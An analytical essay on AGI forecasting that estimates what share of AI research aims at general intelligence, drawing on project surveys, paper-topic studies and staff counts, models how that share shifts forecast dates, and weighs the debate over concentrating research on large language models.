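Most of the forecasts described so far count every AI researcher, including those who work on fraud detection or hospital scans. A forecaster who thinks that only general AI research leads to human-level AI also needs to know what share of the field works on it. Nobody measures this share directly, but a forecaster can estimate it by counting projects that state that general AI is their goal, sorting papers by topic, counting staff at laboratories that build general-purpose models, or asking researchers what they work on. Estimates range from about 1% to about 30% of the field, mainly because the methods count different things.

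### Projects that declare the goal

Seth Baum, who had helped run the AGI-09 survey, later tried to list every active project to build AGI, by which he meant AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. This is a looser standard than human-level AI because a system can be general without being very capable. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017) lists 45 projects, most of them at companies or universities. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, Baum searched eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, 11 technical surveys, two online lists and Google. The three largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain.

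*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search and found 72 projects. A project qualified if it described itself as working on AGI, or if it was trying to build something that counts as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It also had to have published an update in the previous three years, though the update did not have to show progress. Projects that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, had to say explicitly that they were trying to build AGI, because Fitzgerald and colleagues said deep learning would otherwise have dominated the results.

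That rule makes sense for a survey about ethics and policy, but it works less well for forecasting because it leaves out anyone who was improving neural networks in 2020 without mentioning AGI. Much of the later progress towards general systems came from that kind of work.

The increase from 45 to 72 projects is almost entirely due to better searching. In 2020 the team also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, and took suggestions from readers. These methods produced 26 of the 39 projects that were not on the 2017 list. Without them the 2020 total would have been 46. The team also used what it had learned to recount the projects active in 2017, and got 70. By either comparison, the number of AGI projects hardly changed over three years, while the number of AI papers grew quickly. However, a count of projects doesn't measure staff growth at existing laboratories.

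The wider search also found a different mix of institutions doing the work. Some projects appear in two rows of the table because they belong to two kinds of institution.

| Home of the project | 2017, original list | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public companies | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
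| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |

On the original list, universities outnumbered private companies by nearly two to one. The wider search found more companies than universities for the same year, as we would expect, since it added a database of companies. The shift between 2017 and 2020 is smaller but probably real. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the loss of university projects mainly to leaders retiring or leaving for other work. The categories also overlap. The Soar project belonged to both the University of Michigan and a spin-off company, and Marcus Hutter, who led a project at the Australian National University, was on leave at DeepMind.

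These surveys give every project the same weight, which is the main source of error in using them to estimate the share of AI research aimed at general intelligence. The largest project had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues used staff lists and LinkedIn profiles to sort projects into size bands, from about five people or fewer to 50 or more, but the top band has no upper limit.

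As a rough conversion, suppose the four largest projects had 500 people each in 2020 and the other 68 had ten each, for a total of 2,680. That is 12% of Davidson's smaller headcount for the field (22,400) and 1.3% of the larger one (200,000). Two of the four largest projects simulated brains, and leaving them out would lower both percentages by more than a third.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since 2020. Aguirre lists companies that have explicitly said they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His list is based on public statements and the companies' answers to a 2024 survey. It covers only companies and gives no staff numbers.

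A new count would also be harder to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as a once-fringe idea that now guides the leading laboratories' research plans and marketing. Some researchers probably kept quiet about pursuing AGI when it was a fringe idea, but companies now have a reason to claim it as a goal because it attracts investors. Even in 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects with no sign of AGI work beyond a stated focus on it, and listed them separately.

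### Papers by topic

Sorting papers covers far more of the field, but most classification schemes have no category for general AI. In *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) searched papers from 1970 to 2017 for 594 terms from online AI glossaries. They linked terms that appeared in the same papers and used a program to divide the resulting network into clusters. This produced 15 specialities, including expert systems, face recognition, robotics and deep learning, but not general intelligence.

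The same study found that 48% of its 1.1 million AI papers belonged to disciplines other than computer science, mathematics and statistics. If all of these papers only apply AI, at most 52% of the literature can be general AI research. That assumption is reasonable for recent decades but not for the early ones, when engineers, philosophers and psychologists helped to start the field.

ETO divides AI papers from 2017–2022 by subfield:

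| Subfield | Share of AI papers | Growth, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 32% | 121% |
| Robotics | 15% | 54% |
| Natural language processing | 11% | 104% |
| AI safety | 2% | 315% |
| All AI | 100% | 121% |

In the years just before ChatGPT, language research grew slightly more slowly than AI research as a whole. A forecaster in 2022 would have had no reason from these figures to expect the most general systems to come from language research.

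Since then, several studies have measured how many papers concern large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Their results are the closest thing to a published estimate of the share of AI research aimed at general intelligence, and they depend heavily on the criteria for counting a paper.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences, mostly from titles and author-supplied keywords. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to classify 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences as about LLMs or not, based on their titles and abstracts. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first discarded papers that contained none of 90 keywords, then used a larger model to rate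 the remaining abstracts. It counted any paper whose abstract mentions LLMs.

| Papers | Test | Year | Share about LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | Topic is "large language models" | 2025 | 6.5% |
| The same conferences | Keywords include "language model" | 2025 | 19% |
| Vision conferences (Xia and colleagues) | Program judges title and abstract | 2024 | About 10% |
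| Machine learning conferences (Xia and colleagues) | The same | 2024 | About 20% |
| Language conferences (Xia and colleagues) | The same | 2024 | Over 60% |
| Four arXiv categories (Kostikova and colleagues) | Abstract mentions LLMs | Late 2024 | Just over 30% |
| Language conferences and ICLR (Kostikova and colleagues) | The same | Late 2024 | Over 75% |

At ACL, the main language conference, only 447 of the 4,547 papers in 2025 (10%) had the label "large language models" in Khanbayov and Kurban's data. This surely reflects undercounting rather than a collapse of interest in LLMs within a year. Their method misses papers that mention LLMs only in the abstract, and for single conferences it treats "LLM" as a separate label from "large language models". Kostikova and colleagues' method has the opposite problem, because it counts papers whose abstracts mention LLMs only once, as a comparison.

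Even a perfect count of LLM papers would not measure the amount of general AI research. Many of these papers study or use models that other people built. By early 2025, over 30% of the LLM papers in Kostikova and colleagues' data discussed the models' limitations in some depth. Work on limitations might help someone build a more general system, but so might some of the research on robots or games that the count leaves out.

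The choice affects estimates of growth even more than estimates of size. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 in 2022 to 3,720 in 2025, which is growth of at least 122% a year. The total number of papers at the five conferences grew 31% a year over the same period. A forecaster who equated LLM papers with general AI research would conclude that the relevant effort was more than doubling every year.

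Much of that growth must come from people who changed their tools but kept their goals. *Drift Inspector* (2026) examined 748 papers a year from EMNLP, another language conference, between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on parsing, the analysis of grammatical structure, fell by 97%. Translation, dialogue and question answering each lost about four percentage points. Papers on AI agents rose tenfold, and papers on models that combine text with images gained nine points. Work on the older tasks continued, but there was less of it, and it was spread among other topics, where a keyword count would miss it. Someone who built a translation system from scratch in 2020 and used an LLM for it in 2025 may still want only better translations.

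Automatic topic labels are also unreliable. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that the number of papers on parsing nearly doubled between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024, which is hard to reconcile with parsing's near-disappearance from EMNLP. The two programs probably grouped different papers under the same name. In the same comparison, training deep networks was among the five topics that declined most, although few kinds of AI research are more general.

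Sorting papers by conference instead creates a different error, because researchers can change venues without changing what they study. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) followed active researchers in natural language processing (NLP). The share of their papers at language conferences fell from about 80% in 2020 to 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. Sorting by conference would count this as a large move from specialised to general research, even if many of these researchers were still writing the same kind of paper.

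### Companies and the range of their research

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They found that companies increasingly dominate the computing power, data and skilled people that AI research needs. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to companies, and by 2020 almost 70% did. At leading conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

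Counts of papers therefore understate the role of companies most in research on the most general systems. Xia and colleagues found that Google ranked first or second by number of LLM papers every year from 2019 to 2023, but that by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua led. Companies may have published less, and academics can write many papers about a model that a company trained, so this change doesn't show that universities had taken over building LLMs.

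*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) examines whether company research is narrower than other research. The team used a program to sort the words in arXiv abstracts into 750 topics and removed 193 that were too generic or too hard to interpret. They then measured how evenly papers were spread over the remaining topics and how different those topics were from one another. Diversity rose sharply after 2012 but had stagnated since 2017. The team also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, repeating the draw 30 times, and found that the company papers were less diverse on every measure.

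The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for the number of papers each had published. Companies were narrower in all 12 estimates that account for how evenly papers are spread over topics, but only three were statistically significant at the 5% level. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Narrowness may therefore be linked as much to being at the centre of the field as to making a profit.

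Research that uses a narrow range of methods can still serve many purposes. If every researcher worked on one method that could do everything, diversity would be at its lowest, but the share of research that is general would be 100%. Klinger and colleagues found that companies specialised in advertising and product recommendations, but also in reinforcement learning and in making deep learning run well on graphics chips, both of which are useful for almost any task. Academics specialised in medical scans, health care and the ethics of AI.

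### Staff counts and surveys

Because companies build nearly all the largest models, a forecaster could estimate the share of AI research aimed at general intelligence from company headcounts. The forecaster would list the laboratories that train general-purpose models, add up their staff, subtract those who do no research, and divide by the number of AI researchers in the world.

No published study seems to have done this for the whole field. In the earlier example of hiring at frontier laboratories, the laboratories' staff supply 2% of all researcher-years, or 29% if each of them counts as twenty researchers elsewhere. The 2% share and the weight of twenty are both assumptions, so the example shows only how much the answer depends on them.

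The main source of error is deciding who counts as working on general intelligence. Large companies employ people on many unrelated projects, so Fitzgerald and colleagues had to judge how much of each organisation's work concerned AGI before assigning a size. A staff count also leaves out university researchers whose methods the laboratories adopt.

A survey could ask a random sample of authors how they divided their past month's work between systems meant to be competent at many kinds of task and systems meant for one. This would avoid guessing researchers' goals from their employer or vocabulary. No such survey of the field seems to exist, and the AI Impacts surveys contain little information about what their participants are trying to build.

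If 1,000 people answered and 10% of them were general AI researchers, the sampling error would be only about two percentage points either way. Non-response could cause a larger error. If general AI researchers were as under-represented as people from industry were in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, a true share of 20% would appear as 13%.

The wording of the question would probably cause the largest error. An engineer who makes a chatbot faster could truthfully say that her work has nothing to do with general AI or that it supports the most general system in the world, depending on whether the question is about her own aim or the system she works on.

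### When the general model is the product

This ambiguity is fairly new. As Fitzgerald and colleagues recount, general intelligence was one of the first goals of AI research, but it proved so difficult that most researchers turned to narrower problems with immediate uses. The resulting systems were easy to classify as narrow, since a system like Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but do almost nothing else.

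Baum used the term "AGI profit-R&D synergy" for the situation in which long-term AGI research also makes money in the short term. In 2020, he and his co-authors thought the growing number of company projects might be a sign of this synergy, though they noted that general enthusiasm for AI could also explain the growth.

Companies now sell access to general-purpose models, and customers pay for them partly because one model can write, translate and program. Training that makes a model more general therefore also improves the product. Methods also move between research and products. Google researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, in 2017, and it went into commercial systems almost immediately. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* describes how a few companies have begun to erase the old division of labour between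 industry and universities.

A forecaster therefore can't find the share of research aimed at general intelligence by subtracting commercial work from the total, because some of the most general work is commercial and plenty of narrow work, such as the academic research on medical scans, is not.

### Three teams and four rules

Suppose a small field has 100 researchers in three teams. Fifty work at a software firm that has never mentioned AGI, adapting another company's LLM into a coding assistant. Thirty work in the health division of a company that says it intends to build AGI, designing a program that finds tumours in medical images. The other twenty work in that company's model division, reducing the cost of running its chatbot.

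| Rule for general AI research | Coding assistant (50) | Medical images (30) | Cheaper chatbot (20) | General share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer says it is building AGI | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| The work concerns LLMs | Yes | No | Yes | 70% |
| The team belongs to a division that builds a general-purpose model | No | No | Yes | 20% |
| The researchers say they are trying to make AI more general | No | No | No | 0% |

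The first rule depends only on the employer, so it counts the tumour program, the clearest case of narrow work, as research aimed at general intelligence. The share would also rise from 50% to 100% if the software firm announced that it too was building AGI, even if nobody's work changed.

The coding assistant is hard to classify. It serves one product, but programming is a large part of AI research, so a good assistant could speed up work on general systems. The classification can also depend on who builds it. If the company with the chatbot had its model division develop the assistant, the third rule would give 70% instead of 20%.

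The chatbot team works to save money and adds no new abilities. But a model that needs less computing lets a laboratory run more copies on the same computers, and this efficiency matters in forecasts of automated research. Xia and colleagues found that machine learning conferences put a major emphasis on making LLMs smaller and more efficient, so a rule that excludes such work would remove a good part of the LLM papers there.

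A forecaster could count part of a project's work as general, instead of all or none of it. If a fifth of the work on the coding assistant, half of the work on the chatbot's costs, and none of the work on medical images also help to build general systems, the general share is 20%. This method is more useful for forecasting, but the fractions are guesses about how much commercial work contributes to general AI.

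## How the split between general and narrow work changes forecasts

The share of AI research that is general could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. In forecasts based on percentage growth in cumulative effort, this share affects the predicted date only if it changes over time.

### Why a constant share cancels out

Suppose a constant share s of the field's work is general AI research. When the field's cumulative researcher-years grow from C₁ to C₂, cumulative general research grows from sC₁ to sC₂, which is the same proportional increase. Davidson treats each 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years as a trial, so the number of trials is the same whether s is 1% or 30%. With 11% growth, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 5.0% in both cases.

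General effort grows faster than the field as a whole when its share, s, rises. If s rises tenfold in 15 years, it grows by about 17% a year (10^(1/15) ≈ 1.166). If the whole field also grows 11% a year, general effort grows by about 29% a year (1.11 × 1.166 ≈ 1.29). The table applies this to Davidson's formula, using his central first-trial probability.

| General share of AI research | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
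|---|---|
| Constant at any level | 5.0% |
| Rose tenfold over the past 15 years, constant from now on | 7.3% |
| Constant until now, then rises tenfold in 15 years | 8.2% |
| Rose tenfold over the past 15 years and keeps rising at that rate | 10.7% |
| Constant until now, then falls tenfold in 15 years | 2.9% |

A past rise in general AI research affects forecasts even if the rise has ended. After such a rise, most general research is recent, so each new year adds a larger percentage to the total than it would if the amount of research had been steady.

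The current share of researchers doing general work does matter in one way, because it limits how much that share can grow. If 30% do general work today and everyone else switched to it overnight, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 would be 9%. If only 1% do, the same switch would multiply general effort by 100 and raise the chance to 21%.

In the ideas production function, a rising share of general work has a large but limited effect. Suppose again that the share rises tenfold over the next 15 years, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. The field would do as much general research in those 15 years as it would otherwise do in about 29, putting it 14 years ahead. If the share then stopped rising, the lead would keep growing but never exceed 22 years, the time the field takes to grow tenfold at 11% a year.

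### Forecasts that need an absolute amount of effort

How large a share of research is general matters much more to someone who thinks human-level AI will take a particular amount of work. Suppose it takes 10 million researcher-years of general research, and the field now does 250,000 researcher-years of all kinds annually. With steady growth of 11% a year, the field has done about 2.4 million researcher-years so far. If all research, past and future, counts as general, the remaining work will take 14 years. If 30% counts, it will take 25 years, and if 1% counts, it will take 58. Each tenfold cut in the share adds another 22 years.

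Davidson mentions that a forecaster could collect data on how many researcher-years ambitious technologies usually need, although he chose another method. The forecaster would then have to estimate what share of AI research is general, because a figure from another field would presumably count only the people working towards that field's goal. A requirement derived from AI's own history doesn't need this estimate if the share stays constant, because the share cancels out, as in the first section's worked example.

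### Commercial work as a diversion

The complaint that narrow work draws AI away from its original goal is older than the deep learning boom. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described the early shift from general systems to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one specialised area. He believed the field was about to return to general systems, but ten years later he was still arguing for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each.

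If Nilsson was right about the shift, the decades without AGI are weaker evidence that AGI is hard, because fewer people were trying to build it. For example, if the share of general work fell tenfold between 1970 and 1985 and has been constant since, there would have been fewer failed trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.4% instead of 5.0%. The effect is small for the same reason that a later start date changes Davidson's central forecast only a little.

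The share of researchers doing general work can fall even if none of them leave. For example, a field might have 1,000 people in general research and 1,000 in narrow work. If a commercial boom brings in 8,000 newcomers who all do narrow work, the general share falls from 50% to 10%, although general research has lost nobody. If 300 of the general researchers also leave for better-paid product jobs, general effort falls 30%. A forecaster therefore needs to know where the people in narrow work came from, and paper counts don't show this.

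Commerce can also hold back general research by making it more expensive. Neil Thompson, who helped document the growing role of companies in AI, told MIT Sloan that the resources behind deep learning were pricing academics out. Research that a university could once afford may then move to a company or stop. How much is lost depends on whether companies take up the same research, and they have little reason to if it won't make money.

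*AI Perception vs. Reality*, Brooks's chapter in a 2025 AAAI report, reports survey answers on whether hype affects what researchers study. Of those who answered, 74% agreed that hype drives the direction of AI research, and another 12% said that theoretical research was suffering. Only 36% of the survey's 475 participants chose to answer questions on this theme, so the 74% is about 127 people, and those who care about hype were probably more likely to answer. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger group an open question about their single greatest worry, and 5.1% named hype. Many researchers may believe that hype distorts the field without considering it the worst problem with AI.

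Commercial enthusiasm can also end suddenly. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the current boom with the expert systems boom of the 1980s, when companies sold programs built from specialists' rules. He argues that commercial potential drives such booms and that the busts that follow cut research funding too. If a bust halved the field at the end of 2026 and growth then resumed at 11% a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 5.0% to 3.2%.

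### Commercial work as a source of tools and money

Work on narrow programs could still contribute to general AI. In his article, Nilsson expected general programs to use specialised ones as tools, as people do. Today's language models do use search engines and calculators.

The forecaster can allow for this with a spillover rate k, the amount of general research that one year of narrow work is worth. Useful effort is then

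L × [s + k(1 − s)]

where L is the number of researchers. Even a low rate changes the result when s is small. Suppose ten years of narrow work are worth one year of general work (k = 0.1), and the general share rises from 1% to 10% over 15 years. Useful effort per researcher rises from 0.109 to 0.19. This is a 1.7-fold increase, or 3.8% a year instead of 17%. If the rise starts now, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4% instead of the 8.2% in the table.

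Graphics processors are a well-documented example of spillover. Companies developed them to draw images for video games, which requires many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network requires similar calculations. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two gaming cards in less than a week. It won that year's ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Google researchers tested the transformer mainly on translation from English into German and French, and trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018.

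A count of general AI researchers would have left out the engineers who designed gaming cards and, if strict, a team working on translation, though the work of both groups helped general AI. But a famous success is weak evidence about the average narrow project. Apart from revenue, most fraud detectors and recommendation systems have probably given general AI nothing comparable.

Hardware alone may have made the total spillover large. Brundage cites Katja Grace's analysis of several areas of computing, in which better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much to performance as better hardware. If the two contributions add up to the whole, hardware supplied between half and two-thirds of the improvement. Sales to customers with no interest in AI paid for much of that hardware. A forecaster who already accounts for computing power would count this benefit twice by also including it in k.

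Companies have also contributed methods and software. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* credits Google with word2vec and BERT, two important techniques for language modelling, and Microsoft with the first speech recognition system to reach human-level performance. It also discusses how the private sector may reduce the diversity of AI research, so the companies that supply the tools may also narrow how people use them.

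Whether a product's revenue can make up for the researchers moved to it depends heavily on how much progress comes from computing. Suppose a laboratory moves a fifth of its researchers to a product. With the weights Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, 0.33 for staff and 0.67 for computing, research effort falls 7%, and 12% more computing makes up the loss. With Douglas and Verstyuk's weights, 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing, effort falls 16%, and the laboratory needs 2.4 times as much computing to make up the loss. A successful chatbot could easily pay for 12% more computing, but much less easily for 2.4 times as much.

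### The dispute over language models

Critics used to complain that researchers had given up on general systems. Critics today say that too many researchers are pursuing a single kind of general system, the LLM. Some participants at AGI-09 had a similar worry, that funders would back too few approaches.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that scaling up LLMs would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that concentrating on these models slows progress, because researchers explore fewer solutions and may settle on one that is better than similar options but not the best overall. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) compares AI with a farm that grows one crop, and finds that deep learning was very productive but grew at the expense of other lines of research.

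François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He argued that laboratories had stopped publishing their best work and that LLMs had drawn attention and resources away from other research. The delay seems unlikely to have been that long already. Even if all useful research had stopped when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field would have been only four years behind by 2024. Chollet's estimate makes more sense as a prediction of how long researchers would stay on the wrong path.

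Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is hard to place on either side. Davidson cites Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* as an example of the view that computing power is a key driver of AI progress. But Sutton told Patel in 2025 that LLMs imitate what people write and do not learn from the results of their own actions. Someone can therefore expect more computing to produce human-level AI and still think companies are using it on the wrong method.

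Those who expect scaling to be enough rarely discuss what happens to other approaches. Fortune quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as writing that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that AGI could come as early as 2026. They could defend concentrating on one method by arguing that if it already improves predictably with more computing, a dollar spent on it brings a known gain, while a dollar spent on an alternative will probably bring nothing. Researchers who use the same method can also share software and compare results, an advantage that *AI Must Embrace Specialization* concedes.

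Both sides have interests at stake. Fortune notes that predictions of early AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on computing. Academics who work on other approaches would gain funding and students if the field pursued a wider range of methods.

The Computing Community Consortium, which advises on American computing research, also favours spreading work across different approaches. Its *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) drew on discussions with AAAI Fellows and other researchers. In announcing it, the consortium pointed out that symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each produced important applications before another approach replaced them. This history is a good reason to expect further changes of method, but it doesn't show that the next change has to come before human-level AI.

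### What the AAAI survey measured

The most widely quoted evidence on this dispute is the survey for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. In the survey, 76% of respondents said scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a panel member, thought the vast investments in scaling were misplaced, according to TechSpot.

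Of the 475 participants, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. This mix could have made the sample more sceptical of scaling than the field is, but probably not by enough to reverse the majority. If only half of the corporate researchers doubted scaling, about 82% of the others must have doubted it to give the total of 76%. At those rates, the total would still be 66% if corporate researchers made up half of the sample.

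The kind of academic who joins AAAI may matter more. In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. Few people at the labs that build LLMs would agree. Participants also chose which themes to answer, so the 76% probably describes fewer than 475 people.

The survey question about scaling doesn't measure whether concentration delays AGI. A researcher could believe that LLMs will supply nine-tenths of what AGI needs and one more idea the rest. She would have to answer that scaling alone is unlikely to succeed, but she might still want more money for LLMs. The meaning of "current approaches" has also become less clear since the survey. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and use tools, and people disagree about whether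 this is still scaling or a new approach.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite the survey's finding that only 23% of respondents put the direct pursuit of AGI ahead of designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. This roughly indicates how many researchers have AGI as their main goal, but researchers can work on improving general-purpose models without putting AGI first.

### What the results of 2026 say about the critics' claims

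Since the survey, LLM-based systems have improved at several things that critics expected to be difficult for them. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the AAAI panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning and the lack of a structured memory for past events.

METR's measurements are relevant to planning. In its January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on the same measure, which is about the longest METR's tasks can measure reliably.

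This result also weakens a mathematical argument against LLMs in *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, that their errors grow exponentially with the length of what they predict. If a model has the same small chance e of a fatal error at every step, it completes n steps with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. But the number of steps it completes half the time is about 0.69/e, so cutting the error rate to a sixteenth lets it complete tasks 16 times as long with the same success rate. Training can lower the error rate, and a model that detects its mistakes can often repair them. Exponential growth of errors therefore limits task length at a given level of reliability, but doesn't rule out long tasks.

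ARC-AGI-3, the latest test from the foundation Chollet helped to set up, puts systems into unfamiliar environments that people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported a best score of 0.5% among leading models. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context. People solved every environment, so the lower score still leaves a large gap, but the higher one suggests that software around the model can make up for much of its weakness in memory.

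Results in mathematics are even stronger evidence against the critics. The best score on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It would be difficult to argue that LLM-based systems cannot reason at a high level, whatever role symbolic techniques play inside them.

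Other results favour the critics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. None of the tests above measures whether a model keeps learning from experience after training, which is Sutton's main concern. LeCun hadn't changed his mind by September 2026, when he told the French magazine Alliancy that LLMs were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

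These results are better evidence of what LLMs can do than of whether concentrating on them was wise. Task length has doubled faster since 2024, while large amounts of money and talent were going into LLMs. Spreading the same money over more methods might have produced less progress or found something better, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

### Two approaches and one budget

A simple model shows when spreading effort helps. Suppose there are two approaches, A and B, and exactly one can produce human-level AI. Each takes 20 years to finish if the whole field works on it, and nobody can tell that the wrong one has failed until it is finished.

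If everyone works on A first and moves to B only if A fails, AGI takes 20 years if A is right and 40 if B is. If effort is split equally, AGI takes the same time whichever is right, and that time depends on the elasticity of progress to effort. With an elasticity of 1, half the effort gives half the speed, so AGI takes 40 years. With an elasticity of ½, half the effort gives 71% of the speed, so AGI takes 28.3 years. In the table's last plan, 90% of the field works on A and 10% on B. If A fails, everyone moves to B and continues from the progress already made there.

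| Plan | Wait if A is right, elasticity ½ | Wait if B is right, elasticity ½ | Average at even odds, elasticity ½ | Average at even odds, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on A, then on B | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Half on each | 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 40 |
| 90% on A and 10% on B, then everyone on B | 21.1 | 34.4 | 27.7 | 31.1 |

Splitting researchers between approaches helps here only because returns diminish. If the elasticity is 1, a researcher achieves as much in a crowded approach as in an empty one, so working on both at once just delays the first answer. If it is ½, the first few people on a neglected approach achieve a great deal. Moving a tenth of the field to B then delays A by only 1.1 years and saves 5.6 years if A turns out to be wrong, so it is worth doing unless the field is more than 84% sure of A.

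The field can therefore get most of the benefit of diversity from a small minority of researchers working on alternatives to LLMs. Far more than a tenth of AI papers are not about LLMs. But many of those papers are about narrow applications, and the rest are spread over dozens of methods, so very few people may be working on a particular alternative. They may also have too little computing power to test it at a useful scale, which a count of papers would not show.

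The benefit also depends on how soon researchers can recognise failure. If they could tell after five years that A would not work, putting everyone on A first would take 20 or 25 years, an average of 22.5, which is faster than the other plans in the table. Failure is hard to recognise with LLMs because they keep improving and earning money even if they will eventually stall short of human level. But frequent new models and tests give researchers more chances to notice a stall than a method that produces nothing for decades would.

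Concentrating researchers on one approach changes the spread of forecast dates as well as the average. At even odds, putting everyone on A gives a 50% chance of AGI within 25 years and a 50% chance of waiting 40. Splitting researchers evenly between the two approaches gives no chance within 25 years and certainty by year 29, assuming an elasticity of ½. Someone who thinks the field is concentrating on LLMs should therefore give more probability to both early and very late dates. How they divide it between the two depends on how confident they are that LLMs will work.

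### Evidence that would separate the positions

A slowdown would be the clearest evidence for the critics. If general ability stopped improving for several years while computing and staff at the leading laboratories kept growing at their recent rates, LLMs would probably have reached a limit. A slowdown after spending fell would be much weaker evidence, since both sides expect less progress from less effort.

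Researchers could also give an alternative to LLMs as much computing power and as many staff as an earlier LLM had, then test both on tasks that neither team had seen. If the alternative does nearly as well without years of tuning, the field has probably neglected it. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because LLMs benefit from software and chips that engineers have adapted to them.

To learn how much LLMs depend on other research, historians could trace the main idea behind each major LLM improvement since 2020 to the subfield where it began and find out who funded the work. If most of the ideas came from people already working on LLMs, concentrating research on LLMs does little harm. If many came from translation, games or robotics, cutting those fields would slow LLM progress a few years later, even if LLMs are the right approach.

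Dated predictions would help hold both sides to their claims. In the AAAI survey, Brooks reports that 59% of respondents wanted a public record of predictions about AI's abilities, with regular checks (the detailed answers add up to 69%, so one of these numbers must be wrong). For the record to be useful in this dispute, its keepers would have to specify in advance which systems count as scaled-up LLMs. Otherwise, critics could credit any success to a new idea, and supporters could blame any failure on too little scale.
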